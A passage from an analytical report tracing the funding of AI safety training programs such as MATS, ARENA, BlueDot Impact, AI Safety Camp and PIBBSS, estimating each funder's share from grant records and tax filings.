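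Dividing the payment by spending gives another figure. If the fellowship spent $1.5 million in its first year and saved the rest of its money, Funder A's payment would equal 67% of spending. If the tax return listed only $1.25 million of that spending as the cost of the fellowship and the other $250,000 as general management, the payment would equal 80% of the fellowship's listed cost.

So far, the example assumes that the undisclosed $500,000 came from other people. If it was an unpublished grant from Funder A, A supplied $1.5 million of the $1.8 million, or 83%, and the recorded share of 77% is too low. An outsider who knew the fellowship's total income but not its private donors could only say that A's share was between 56% and 83%, before allowing for the pledge.

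The public copy of Schedule B could narrow this range. If it listed contributors of $1 million, $300,000 and $500,000, the $500,000 probably didn't come directly from Funder A, because the filer would have combined it with A's other payment. But A could have sent it through a donor-advised fund, which would appear as a separate contributor with no name.

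## Who has paid for MATS?

Coefficient Giving has supported MATS since its first cohort and now pays for almost all of it. In 2025, MATS received $20.9 million in cash donations, of which $20.0 million (96%) came from Coefficient Giving or directly from Good Ventures, which usually pays Coefficient Giving's grants. About 1% came from SFF.

These figures are unusually reliable because they come from MATS's own list of donations, which begins in 2024, when the program became independent. Other organizations held its money before then, so the shares for earlier years have to come from the funders' databases.

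### Grants before MATS was independent

MATS began as a joint project of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a Stanford University group that studies threats to civilization, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI). BERI is a charity that provides free services to university groups working on such threats, according to EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. The earliest recorded grant is from November 2021, when Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended $195,000 to BERI. Open Philanthropy described MATS as a two-month program in which students would work under a mentor to research AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

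The budget grew quickly. Open Philanthropy lists a grant of $1,008,127 to BERI for the second cohort in April 2022. It revised that figure in January 2023 and doesn't give the original. LTFF added $316,000 in June 2022. In October, Open Philanthropy recommended $457,380 to Conjecture, an AI company in London, for a London extension to a cohort that had started in Berkeley. Open Philanthropy says the money was for office space and operations support.

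Coefficient Giving split its support for the third cohort between BERI and another nonprofit, AI Safety Support. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars* lists $2,047,268 for BERI in November 2022, and Open Philanthropy lists $1,538,000 for AI Safety Support. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* lists a further $245,000 for another London extension. Altogether, Coefficient Giving awarded at least $3.83 million for this cohort, almost 20 times what it awarded for the first.

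For the fourth cohort, Open Philanthropy lists $1,240,840 for AI Safety Support in June 2023 and mentions a separate grant to BERI without giving the amount. If it divided the money in the same proportion as for the third cohort, BERI's grant was about $1.7 million. For the winter 2023–24 cohort, Open Philanthropy lists $732,631 for AI Safety Support's collaboration with BERI. BERI may also have received its own grant for that cohort, but Open Philanthropy doesn't list one in that entry.

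The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) made its first grants to MATS in the second half of 2023. It lists $345,000 from Jaan Tallinn for the main program and $97,000 for MATS London Ltd, both through BERI.

A search for MATS in the recipient column would miss all of Coefficient Giving's grants for the program from this period. Of the $7.46 million on record, AI Safety Support received $3.51 million, BERI $3.25 million and Conjecture $0.70 million. A search for BERI would also return grants for SERI's summer fellowships, a separate program that Coefficient Giving funded through BERI. Open Philanthropy lists $210,000 for fellows' stipends in 2021, and its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowships (2022)* lists another $400,000. SFF's table also has $347,000 for BERI's work with SERI in the first half of 2021, before MATS existed. Some of that money may have helped to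 start MATS, but none of these entries mentions MATS, so the table below leaves them out.

| Awarded | Funder | Amount | Recipient of record | Cohort or purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2021 | Coefficient Giving | $195,000 | BERI | First cohort |
| Apr 2022 | Coefficient Giving | $1,008,127 | BERI | Second cohort |
| Jun 2022 | LTFF | $316,000 (or $300,000) | SERI MATS | Eight-week program |
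| Oct 2022 | Coefficient Giving | $457,380 | Conjecture | London extension |
| Nov 2022 | Coefficient Giving | $2,047,268 | BERI | Third cohort |
| Nov 2022 | Coefficient Giving | $1,538,000 | AI Safety Support | Third cohort |
| Apr 2023 | Coefficient Giving | $245,000 | Conjecture | London extension, third cohort |
| Jun 2023 | Coefficient Giving | $1,240,840 | AI Safety Support | Fourth cohort |
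| 2023 | Coefficient Giving | Unknown | BERI | Fourth cohort |
| Second half of 2023 | SFF | $345,000 | BERI | General support |
| Second half of 2023 | SFF | $97,000 | BERI | MATS London |
| Nov 2023 | Coefficient Giving | $732,631 | AI Safety Support | Winter 2023–24 |
| May 2024 | Coefficient Giving | $2,381,609 | AI Safety Support | Summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 |
| Jun 2024 | Coefficient Giving | $3,382,029 | MATS Research | Summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 |
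| 2024 | SFF | $639,000 | MATS Research | General support |
| Oct 2024 | Coefficient Giving | $709,567 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Dec 2024 | Coefficient Giving | $660,000 | MATS Research | Research expenses, winter 2024–25 |
| Mar 2025 | Coefficient Giving | $2,321,550 | MATS Research | Extensions, winter 2024–25 |
| May 2025 | Coefficient Giving | $23,648,000 | MATS Research | Two years of support |
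| 2025 | SFF | $289,000 | MATS Research | General support |

The known amounts total $42.3 million. Coefficient Giving accounts for 96% of this, SFF for 3% and LTFF for less than 1%. More than half of the total is the two-year award from May 2025, and MATS had probably not received the full award by the end of that year.

SFF's 2026 list does not include MATS, though SFF is still adding recommendations. MATS's list for 2026 includes donated software access from OpenAI but no cash.

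### Why the 2023 tax filing reveals so little

MATS Research, the charity that now runs the program, was formed in 2023. For that year it filed only Form 990-N, a brief notice with no breakdown of income or donors. ProPublica's commonly used database of American charities leaves out these notices.

Funders made at least $2.66 million in new awards for the program in 2023, but the money went to organizations other than MATS Research. Siviq, which republishes charities' tax data, shows that MATS Research reported no revenue for 2023 and began 2024 with no assets.

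BERI's tax returns include some of the missing money, but they are hard to use. Grantable's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* lists $19.6 million in grants to BERI between 2020 and 2024, including $12.9 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Both Coefficient Giving and SFF have sent MATS money through that foundation, so its name doesn't identify the original donor. The grant descriptions rarely help either. Cause IQ, another site that compiles tax data, lists a $4.8 million grant from the foundation to BERI with the purpose "Public Safety".

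Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give away money, gave BERI $881,000 in a grant labeled for MATS London and two university collaborations. SFF had recommended grants from Tallinn for all three in 2023. So Founders Pledge seems to have been passing on Tallinn's money, which helps explain a payment to MATS the following year.

### Cash received in 2024 and 2025

From 2024 onward, readers can compare what the funders announced with what MATS lists as received. The table combines payments from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures.

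| Payer | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures | $4,042,029 | $20,011,710 |
| BERI | $1,500,000 | $450,000 |
| Founders Pledge | $584,000 | – |
| SFF | – | $289,000 |
| Foresight Institute | $70,000 | – |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | – | $68,294 |
| Vanguard Charitable | $44,000 | – |
| Schwab Charitable | – | $50,000 |
| Manifund | $8,365 | $10,400 |
| Tanmay Khattar | – | $12,000 |
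| **Total** | **$6,248,394** | **$20,891,404** |

MATS's tax return for 2024 supports the list, reporting revenue of $6,308,393, which is $59,999 more than the list's total. The return uses the accrual method and shows that MATS was still owed $60,000 at the end of the year, which accounts for the gap to within a dollar. The $60,000 may be the $10,000 from Manifund and the $50,000 from Schwab Charitable that arrived in early 2025, but the return doesn't name the source.

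SFF is missing from the 2024 column even though it recommended $639,000 that year. Its money almost certainly arrived through Founders Pledge. MATS had already received $55,000 of the $639,000 as a speculation grant, which left $584,000, the exact amount Founders Pledge paid on December 27. The $55,000 doesn't appear separately on MATS's list, so it probably went through BERI.

The tax return also suggests that MATS's accountants treated the $584,000 payment as one private donor's money. To show that it has broad public support, a charity subtracts the part of each private donor's contributions that exceeds 2% of its total support. Money from other publicly supported charities is normally exempt. MATS subtracted $457,832, which is exactly $584,000 minus 2% of its total support. However, the accountants may simply not have applied the exemption to Founders Pledge.

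This calculation also shows why "public support" on a tax return is a poor guide to how many donors a program depends on. Coefficient Giving's $4.0 million came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and MATS subtracted none of it from its public support. On the tax return, 93% of MATS's support in 2024 counted as public, although about two-thirds of its cash came from Coefficient Giving.

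### Two awards for the same two cohorts

In May 2024, Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* listed $2,381,609 for MATS's sixth and seventh cohorts. A month later, Good Ventures' *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* listed $3,382,029 for the same cohorts. Because the titles are almost identical, a reader could mistake the second record for a correction of the first.

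The two entries almost certainly describe separate awards. They name different recipients, and each covers two grants. MATS's list also includes the full amount of the larger award, received as $3,000,000 in June 2024 and $382,029 in November. It shows no payment matching the smaller award, which is consistent with that money going to AI Safety Support. Coefficient Giving had also funded the third cohort through two organizations.

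AI Safety Support probably used its part to pay the fellows. MATS's 2024 tax return lists no grants to individuals and total expenses of $2.9 million, which seems low for a year in which it ran two cohorts with stipends, housing and offices. No public payment record confirms that AI Safety Support received its money. If both awards are real, Coefficient Giving committed $5.76 million to these cohorts, and counting them as one award would understate the total by between $2.4 million and $3.4 million.

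The larger award, $3,382,029, also appears under two focus areas. Good Ventures lists it under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", while Open Philanthropy lists it under potential risks from advanced AI. Perhaps the two grants came from different budgets.

### Which awards explain the 2025 payments?

Coefficient Giving paid MATS Research $4,042,029 in 2024. That equals the sum of its published awards, one of $3,382,029 and a December award of $660,000.

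The 2025 payments are harder to match. MATS received $11,823,980 in July through the National Philanthropic Trust, a charity that runs donor-advised funds. Twice that amount is $23,647,960, which is $40 less than the two-year award. July's payment was presumably the first half of the award, and the published award figure is probably rounded to the nearest thousand.

The other three payments totaled $8,187,730. Good Ventures paid $1,520,150 and $3,038,300 on consecutive days in May, and Coefficient Giving sent $3,629,280 through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in September. None of these amounts matches a published award. Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses (2025)* lists two grants totaling $2,321,550 in March, which could account for some of the money from May. The $709,567 award from October 2024 could account for a little more, if MATS Research was the recipient.

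The two awards together leave about $5.2 million of the 2025 payments unexplained. Coefficient Giving may have made another award that is missing from the public records, in which case the second half of the two-year award would bring MATS another $11.8 million. Or it may have paid more than half of the two-year award in the first year, in which case as little as $6 million might remain. MATS's list of 2026 donations should eventually show which happened.

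MATS's 2025 tax return will make its funding look less concentrated than it was. Coefficient Giving provided 96% of the year's cash, but the money came through three payers, the largest of which, the National Philanthropic Trust, supplied 57%. A reader with only the amounts from the public return could reasonably conclude that MATS's biggest donor gave a little over half.

### Whose money came through BERI?

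BERI paid MATS $450,000 in March 2025, but MATS's list doesn't show whose money it was. BERI had also made four payments in 2024, totaling $1.5 million. The first was $1,000, probably to test the transfer, and the second, four days later, was $499,000. The other two were $500,000 each.

These round sums suggest that BERI was handing over a balance it had held for MATS as fiscal sponsor. If so, the $450,000 was probably a mix of older grants. The known grants to BERI for MATS through 2023 were $3.25 million from Coefficient Giving and $442,000 from SFF, so Coefficient Giving supplied 88% of the total. Its share of the balance may have been different, because MATS had already spent much of the older money.

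It is probably a coincidence that SFF's two grants from 2023 add up to almost $450,000. The total is $8,000 too low, and BERI had already sent MATS more than three times as much in 2024. BERI could also have made a grant from its own funds, in which case the likely donors are different. By July 2022, BERI had received more than $7 million from Tallinn and more than $3.3 million from Coefficient Giving.

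The original donor of the $450,000 is therefore unknown, but this hardly affects the funders' shares for 2025. Coefficient Giving's share would be 98% if all of the $450,000 came from it, and SFF's would be just under 4% if all of it came from Tallinn.

The same uncertainty matters much more for 2024, when BERI supplied 24% of MATS's cash. Coefficient Giving's share was 65% if it provided none of BERI's money and 89% if it provided all of it. SFF's share was 9% if only the Founders Pledge payment was Tallinn's, but could have been as high as 17% if BERI's payments included the $55,000 speculation grant and everything SFF had given for MATS in 2023.

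### LTFF's grant in 2022

LTFF's grant appears as $316,000 in the managers' payout report and as $300,000 elsewhere. The smaller number could be a rounded figure or an early one that LTFF later raised. MATS's list starts too late to show which is right.

The payout report is the better source because the managers who made the grant wrote it, but some amounts in LTFF's reports differ from what the fund eventually paid. The discrepancy has little effect on the shares. LTFF accounts for 5.9% of the grants recorded for MATS in 2022 with the higher figure and 5.6% with the lower one. MATS lists no payments from LTFF in 2024 or 2025.

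### Each funder's share by year

The figures through 2023 are recorded shares, based on the year of the award. The figures for 2024 and 2025 are shares of the cash that MATS Research received.

| Year | Coefficient Giving | SFF | LTFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 100% | – | – |
| 2022 | 94% | – | 6% |
| 2023 | 83%, or about 90% with the missing BERI grant | 17%, or about 10% | – |
| 2024 | 65–89% | 9–17% | – |
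| 2025 | 96–98% | 1–4% | – |

The adjusted figures for 2023 use the estimate of $1.7 million for Coefficient Giving's grant to BERI. The ranges for 2024 and 2025 depend on where BERI's money originally came from, so the two funders can't both be at the top of their ranges.

Coefficient Giving's 2024 share probably understates its share of the whole program's funding, because it leaves out the award to AI Safety Support. If AI Safety Support received all $2.38 million that year, Coefficient Giving supplied between 74% and 92% of the combined money. This is closer to its share in other years, so the apparent dip in 2024 may mostly reflect which organization received the money.

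Comparing Coefficient Giving's 2024 payments with MATS Research's spending would be misleading. The payments equaled 138% of spending because more than half of the year's income was still unspent at the end of December. MATS received $660,000 from Coefficient Giving the day before the year ended.

Combining 2024 and 2025 reduces the effect of timing. Coefficient Giving supplied 89% of MATS Research's cash over the two years, or 96% if all of BERI's money originally came from Coefficient Giving.

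### How much does MATS depend on Coefficient Giving?

Without Coefficient Giving, MATS would have had to shrink drastically in 2025. Its cash from all other sources came to about $880,000. That would cover the current $19,200 stipend for about 45 fellows in one cohort, with nothing left for housing, compute or staff. MATS planned for 120 fellows in summer 2026 alone.

MATS has become more dependent on Coefficient Giving, whose payments rose about fivefold between 2024 and 2025. Over the same period, payments from everyone else except BERI fell from about $706,000 to $430,000, mostly because SFF gave less. SFF's evaluators estimate how much good additional money would do, and they may have seen MATS as a weaker candidate because it had a new $23.6 million award. MATS may also have asked for less, or not applied at all in 2026.

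Coefficient Giving gave MATS $20 million in 2025, about 5% of the roughly $400 million it gave for AI safety that year. It could cut this support without much effect on its own budget, but no other payer on MATS's list has given even a tenth as much in a year.

MATS is unlikely to collapse suddenly while the two-year award lasts, which is probably until mid-2027. It had $3.4 million in net assets at the end of 2024, but donors had restricted $2.9 million of that to particular purposes or periods. Only about $440,000 was unrestricted, which would not have replaced Coefficient Giving's support for long.

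## Who has paid for ARENA, BlueDot, AI Safety Camp and other technical programs?

Like MATS, ARENA and BlueDot Impact have received nearly all their recorded grants from Coefficient Giving. AI Safety Camp has no recorded grant from Coefficient Giving and has relied on a changing mix of institutional funders and small donors. PIBBSS has large pledges from SFF, though these may or may not have been paid.

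There is less evidence for these programs than for MATS. Most of the amounts below are awards, so most of the percentages are recorded shares. BlueDot and AI Safety Camp have disclosed enough about their income for a rough check of these shares.

### ARENA

Coefficient Giving started with $18,800 in February 2023. Its award in January 2025 was 55 times as large.

| Awarded | Amount | Recipient of record | Focus area |
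|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2023 | $18,800 | ARENA | Potential risks from advanced AI |
| Probably May 2023 | $146,165 | AI Safety Support | Potential risks from advanced AI |
| Probably May 2023 | $223,569 | Conjecture | Potential risks from advanced AI |
| Nov 2023 | £100,000 ($127,350) | ARENA | Potential risks from advanced AI |
| Jul 2024 | £245,895 ($318,272) | ARENA | Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building |
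| Jan 2025 | £845,790 ($1,037,061) | ARENA | Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building |
| **Total** | **$1,871,217** | | |

The grants to AI Safety Support and Conjecture are the easiest to miss. Open Philanthropy describes them as a pair for the same program, which Conjecture hosted. Searching the recipient column for ARENA would miss both, which together make up a fifth of the total. Open Philanthropy's cross-references don't lead to them either. Each entry normally mentions the previous grant, but the November 2023 entry skips these two and mentions the February grant, presumably because the pair went to other organizations.

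The May date is an inference from the entry for a later grant to Conjecture, which followed "our May 2023 support" for the company. Longterm Wiki's *Conjecture* reproduces that entry. The later grant was $223,134 for a four-week AI security bootcamp for twenty people, or about $11,000 each. The total is only $435 less than Conjecture's grant for ARENA, so someone removing duplicates could easily delete one of them.

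Coefficient Giving also moved ARENA from one focus area to another between 2023 and 2024, so the grants for advanced AI alone add up to $516,000, just over a quarter of the total.

Open Philanthropy first listed the latest award as £817,200, then raised that amount by £28,590 in a version updated in May 2025. The table uses the later amount.

Coefficient Giving accounts for 100% of ARENA's recorded funding. This is weak evidence that ARENA has no other funder, because the comparison includes only one other list, SFF's, and ARENA isn't on it. A grant from LTFF or a private donor would lower the share. But for the share to fall to half, other donors would need to have given $1.87 million, as much as Coefficient Giving did, and a gift of that size to a bootcamp would probably have attracted notice.

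It is also unclear who paid for ARENA's most recent rounds. The January 2025 entry lists no grant term, and ARENA was still running a full course in London in summer 2026, so either the award lasted well into a second year or a later grant is missing from the table. A later grant would most likely have come from Coefficient Giving, but nothing on record confirms this.

### BlueDot Impact

BlueDot's grants from Coefficient Giving are much larger, and the latest one accounts for 84% of the total.

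| Awarded | Amount | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Jun 2022 | $2,009,000 | Not stated |
| Jul 2023 | £300,000 ($388,890) | Not stated |
| Aug 2024 | $2,468,511 (first published as $4,977,548) | Two years |
| 2025 | $25,649,888 | Three years |
| **Total** | **$30,516,289** | |

All four grants to BlueDot were for general support, so they could pay for courses in other subjects, such as biosecurity, as well as AI safety. Good Ventures lists the first under work to grow the effective altruism community. Open Philanthropy lists the second under growing the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks, and the last two are under Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, like ARENA's. A search of only the AI focus area would therefore miss all of Coefficient Giving's grants to BlueDot.

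Open Philanthropy's *BlueDot Impact* (2024) lists the 2024 award as £3,867,018, or about $5.0 million, over two years. Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact* lists $2,468,511 and notes that the amount changed in February 2025. Open Philanthropy's own list of grants also gives the lower figure, so an analyst who relied on the 2024 page would overstate BlueDot's funding by about $2.5 million.

The award shrank to almost exactly half its original size within six months of being announced. Coefficient Giving may have canceled the second year's money because it was already planning a larger award, although the revised entry still lists a two-year term.

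SFF lists no grants to BlueDot, so Coefficient Giving again accounts for 100% of its recorded funding. But BlueDot says it has raised $71 million, and Coefficient Giving's published awards come to 43% of that. The remaining $40 million or more does not appear in the public grant records.

The 2026 audit's much lower figure for BlueDot is fairly close to the total of the published awards, so the audit's compiler may have just added up the amounts on the same grant pages.

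The missing money could have come from other donors or from Coefficient Giving. It's also unclear whether the total BlueDot "raised" is money promised or money received. Coefficient Giving's share depends heavily on both answers.

| What the $71 million includes | Coefficient Giving's share |
|---|---|
| All of its published awards, with the rest from other donors | 43% |
| Only two of three equal payments from its 2025 award, with the rest from other donors | 31% |
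| All of its published awards, with the rest from its unpublished grants | 100% |

Organizations usually count a signed commitment as money raised, so 31% is probably too low. An unpublished grant from Coefficient Giving is quite plausible, because it publishes recent grants late and was planning to spend far more on AI safety in 2026 than in 2025. So the true share is more likely above 43% than below it, but the records don't show by how much.

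BlueDot's grantmaking suggests that it has a large source of income besides the published awards. Manifund lists BlueDot as a grantmaker that gave nothing in 2025 and expected to give $11 million in 2026. The three-year award averages $8.5 million a year, which wouldn't cover those grants even if BlueDot spent nothing on courses or staff. A second large gift is the simpler explanation, though Coefficient Giving could have paid most of the award early.

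These grants also make it harder to tell how much of BlueDot's training Coefficient Giving has funded. BlueDot has given away $12.6 million, and some donors may have provided money specifically for that. If none of the $12.6 million came from Coefficient Giving's published awards, those awards would make up 52% of the remaining $58.4 million. Manifund also cites Coefficient Giving's money for BlueDot as an example of funding that field-wide totals may count twice.

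BlueDot's British accounts are the natural place to look for its yearly income, though they may not state it. A dated list of payments like MATS's would make the figures much quicker to find.

### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp has had many more funders than ARENA but has received much less money. It runs online, and participants work part-time in teams, each on a project proposed by a research lead.

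| Period | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| To July 2022 | EA Funds, including LTFF | $180,000 |
| 2021 | "SFP" | $35,000 |
| Second half of 2021 | SFF (Tallinn) | $130,000 |
| Year before the 2025 appeal | SFF speculation grants | $30,000 |
| Year before the 2025 appeal | Donors on Manifund | $65,500 |
| Year before the 2025 appeal | Other private donors | $7,500 |
| 2025 appeal | Donors on Manifund | $45,115 |
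| 2025 | SFF (Tallinn) | $90,000, plus up to $110,000 |
| 2026 | SFF (Tallinn) | $90,000, plus up to $28,000 |
| 2026 | SFF (Moskovitz) | $137,000 |
| **Total** | | **$810,115 to $948,115** |

The total leaves out $290,000 from the FTX Future Fund, the camp's largest funder in its early years. Including it brings the camp's recorded funding to between $1.10 million and $1.24 million. SFF's share of that is 43% if nothing was paid on either pledge and 50% if both were paid in full, not counting any unrecorded gifts that unlocked the pledges.

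The early figures come mostly from EA Forum's *AI Safety Camp*, which gives totals up to July 2022. LTFF's listed grants to the camp total $139,000, which is $41,000 less than the EA Funds total. EA Funds runs several funds besides LTFF, so another may have given the rest. The largest LTFF grant, listed in Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), was $85,000, about 5% of what the fund awarded in that round. "SFP" is probably Survival and Flourishing Projects, a smaller program related to SFF.

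#### A year's income

AI Safety Camp has published a list of all the money it raised in a year, which is rare for a program of its size. *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, a 2025 appeal on the donation platform Manifund by Remmelt Ellen, an organizer of the camp, reports $65,500 from donors on Manifund, $7,500 from other private donors and $30,000 in SFF speculation grants over the previous 12 months.

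The camp raised $103,000, of which donors on Manifund gave 64%, SFF 29% and other private donors 7%. These are the true funder shares if the list is complete. SFF's table omits its $30,000 because SFF made no main grant to the camp that year. An estimate from the four grant databases alone would miss all of the camp's income for the year.

The money supported the camp's tenth edition, which had 32 projects and 405 applications. ARENA's award in January 2025 was ten times as large.

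#### What the next edition cost

In the 2025 appeal, the camp's organizers said that with $15,000 they would help ten projects without running a full camp. With $40,000 they could run 25 projects, because that amount and the roughly $21,000 left from earlier camps would pay two organizers $30,500 each. Another $30,000 would pay for a third organizer, and $300,000 would also cover stipends of $1,500 for each research lead and $1,000 for each team member.

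The appeal raised $45,115 from 24 donations, enough for the two salaries but not for a third organizer.

SFF's 2025 grant made the following year easier for AI Safety Camp. In January 2026, Ellen wrote in *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* that up to $90,000 of SFF's $110,000 matching pledge remained, and the organizers later said $50,000 remained. The camp had apparently raised enough to claim $60,000, so SFF's 2025 grant was probably worth at least $150,000. It could be less if SFF didn't accept some of the donations.

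#### Why the camp has struggled to raise money

AI Safety Camp's organizers describe their funding as erratic. According to Ellen, they ran some editions on very little and then suddenly received a large grant. They ran the ninth edition as volunteers and extended the fundraising deadline for the tenth by two weeks to avoid canceling it. Ellen thinks the uncertainty makes the camp worse because the organizers can't commit to it fully or plan several editions ahead.

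Ellen says that when SFF made only speculation grants, one person's feedback on the camp was enthusiastic. SFF also explained that it had about 100 projects to consider and that money was tighter since Coefficient Giving had stopped funding the rationalist community, a movement interested in clear reasoning and AI risk that overlaps with effective altruism.

AI Safety Camp's organizers had mostly not applied to Coefficient Giving. They thought its programs favored university courses and people it considered especially promising, whereas the camp isn't affiliated with a university and tries to admit a wider range of people. A short application in early 2023 failed. The organizers also suspect that their public criticism of Coefficient Giving for supporting AI companies hurt their chances.

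Some funders also had doubts about the work, so poor fit is only part of the explanation. An evaluator who considered the camp for LTFF was unexcited by nearly all of one edition's research leads and recommended against a grant, though he still thought well of LTFF's earlier support. Austin Chen, who gave $1,000 to the 2025 appeal, was puzzled that other donors weren't more interested, but said he was wary of projects aimed at stopping or pausing AI development. Ellen replied that the camp hosted about five such projects a year and about five times as many others.

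A commenter on *Funding case AI Safety Camp 11*, another version of the appeal, suggested letting donors pay only for the projects they liked, which would have avoided this problem. The organizers were reluctant because they spend more than half their time on communications and logistics for everyone, and because they thought separate fundraising could set participants against one another.

The same appeal counts $1.4 million in grants to projects that started at the camp. These grants are some evidence that funders valued what the camp produced, but none of the money went to the camp itself. Including it would more than double the camp's recorded funding.

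SFF's renewed support for AI Safety Camp in 2025 suggests that funders disagree about the camp, though the decision rested on only the three evaluators in SFF's Freedom Track.

### PIBBSS

PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, brings researchers from fields such as biology and the social sciences into AI safety. SFF has recommended three grants to it.

| Round | Guaranteed | Matching pledge | Maximum |
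|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $186,000 | – | $186,000 |
| 2025 | $20,000 | $994,000 | $1,014,000 |
| 2026 | $82,000 | $482,000 | $564,000 |
| **Total** | **$288,000** | **$1,476,000** | **$1,764,000** |

All the money SFF gave or pledged to PIBBSS is Tallinn's. Pledges make up 84% of the maximum PIBBSS could have received from SFF, so the actual amount could be anywhere from about a fifth of what MATS has received from SFF to more than MATS's total.

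A recorded share based on SFF's table alone would be 100%, which is useless here. If SFF paid any of the pledges, other donors must have given money too.

The terms of the pledge do set some limits on SFF's share. The next table applies SFF's matching rates, from $0.25 to $4 for each outside dollar, to the 2025 grant. The table uses hypothetical amounts for the outside donations and assumes that all of them qualify and that PIBBSS has no other income.

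| Outside donations | SFF's share if the pledge pays nothing | At $0.25 per dollar | At $1 per dollar | At $4 per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 7% | 25% | 52% | 80% |
| $1 million | 2% | 21% | 50% | 50% |
| $4 million | 0.5% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

If PIBBSS raised $1 million from other donors, SFF could have supplied a negligible share of its budget or half of it. If SFF paid the whole pledge, its share could be at most about 80%, because even at the most generous matching rate PIBBSS would have had to raise $248,500 elsewhere. So even with the pledge fully paid, PIBBSS couldn't have depended on SFF quite as completely as MATS depends on Coefficient Giving.

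In 2026 SFF offered PIBBSS four times as much guaranteed money as in 2025 and a pledge about half as large. PIBBSS may have had trouble collecting the first pledge, or the evaluators may have had a different view of what it needed. A statement from PIBBSS about how much it collected would be stronger evidence than the new offer.

Searching by receiving charity would greatly overstate PIBBSS's total, because Principles of Intelligence also receives grants for other projects. Those projects have $393,000 in guaranteed money from SFF's 2026 grants, almost five times PIBBSS's own $82,000.

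All three PIBBSS grants are for general support. PIBBSS does research as well as running its fellowship, so even the guaranteed $288,000 is an upper limit on the fixed money SFF gave for training.

### Other technical programs

Records for eight other programs are much less complete. In the table, "blank" means the amount is unknown. The program may well have large grants from Coefficient Giving, LTFF or private donors.

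| Program | What it offers | SFF grants | Other funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apart Research | Research hackathons and follow-up projects | $294,000 (2024) | Blank |
| Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative | Fellowships and student programs in Massachusetts | $496,000 (2026) | Blank |
| Astra Fellowship | Mentored research in Berkeley | No row | $617,000 for participants, through AI Safety Support (unconfirmed) |
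| ML4Good | Short bootcamps | No row | Blank |
| SPAR | Part-time, remote research with mentors | No row | Blank |
| LASR Labs | Team research in London | No row | Blank |
| Pivotal | Research fellowship in London | No row | Blank |
| ERA | Research fellowship in Cambridge, England | No row | Blank |

The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative's money came from Tallinn ($340,000) and Moskovitz ($156,000). Apart's grant and the Initiative's are for general support, so some of the money may have paid for work other than training.

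The Astra figure still needs checking because it doesn't yet have a matching page from the funder. If it is right, AI Safety Support has handled money for participants or operations at MATS, ARENA and Astra, so an unlabeled payment to AI Safety Support could be for any of the three.

Constellation runs Astra, Kairos runs SPAR and Arcadia Impact runs LASR Labs. None of these three organizations has a row in SFF's table either, so the different names don't explain the absence of SFF grants. A missing row still doesn't rule out a speculation grant, as AI Safety Camp's $30,000 shows.

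### One main funder or several?

| Program | Grants on record | Largest recorded funder | Recorded share | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA | $1.9 million | Coefficient Giving | 100% | Probably high, but only SFF's list was available for comparison |
| BlueDot | $30.5 million | Coefficient Giving | 100% | Too high if other donors gave any of the missing $40 million |
| AI Safety Camp | $1.1–1.2 million | SFF | 43–50% | Fairly good, though it hides large changes over time |
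| PIBBSS | $0.3–1.8 million | SFF | 100% | Not usable without the outside donations |

Of these programs, ARENA most clearly depends on one funder. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding it, ARENA would have no recorded source of money. It is unclear whether BlueDot has one dominant funder or two large ones, but its three-year award gives it time to find others.

AI Safety Camp is the only one of the four programs with a clear mix of funders on record, but its funding was still not secure. The FTX Future Fund collapsed in late 2022, LTFF declined to fund a later edition, and SFF's table shows no grant to the camp between 2021 and 2025. The camp seems to have had many funders mainly because it never found a large one. ARENA's January 2025 award was almost as large as all the camp's recorded funding since 2018.

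Still, having a mixture of funders probably saved the camp. Small donors gave $73,000 in the year when SFF made no main grant, and the tenth edition went ahead with more projects than the ninth. The camp could run on that amount because it is remote, treats stipends as optional and has organizers who will work for very little. A program like ARENA, which houses its participants in London for five weeks, couldn't have survived on it.

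The camp's funding has also become more concentrated. Since the start of 2025, SFF has supplied 88% of the camp's recorded money if the 2025 pledge paid nothing, or 73% if it paid in full and the donations that unlocked it were all additional to the $45,115 from Manifund. Both figures exclude the small 2026 pledge. SFF's guaranteed grants in this period come from two donors, Tallinn (57%) and Moskovitz (43%), so the camp wouldn't lose all of SFF's money if one of them stopped giving.

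## Who has paid for AI policy fellowships?

Coefficient Giving supplied all of the Horizon Institute's income in 2022, the year the institute was founded. For the other policy fellowships discussed here, it isn't clear what share of the money came from each funder. The records mostly show grants to the institute that runs the fellowship, often from only one funder.

Funding for policy fellowships is harder to trace than funding for a bootcamp like ARENA because the organizations that run the fellowships usually also do research or advise governments. Funders tend to give these organizations general support, and only an organization's own cost breakdown can show how much of that money went to its fellowship.

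Estimating a funder's share of a fellowship also requires knowing which other grants were reserved for it. Suppose an institute spends $4 million, including $1 million on a fellowship. Funder A gives $2 million in general support, Funder B gives $600,000 for the fellowship alone, and other donors give $1.4 million in general support. Funder A has paid for half of the institute's spending, but general support covers only $400,000 of the fellowship's cost. A's proportional share of that is about $235,000, or 24% of the fellowship's cost.

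| Fellowship | What the records support | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | A share for the institute and the fellowship in 2022, then only a wide range for the institute | Later money came mostly through donor-advised funds |
| GovAI | A rough recorded share for the institute | No breakdown of costs or full income |
| IAPS | Neither | Nothing to compare with SFF's grants |
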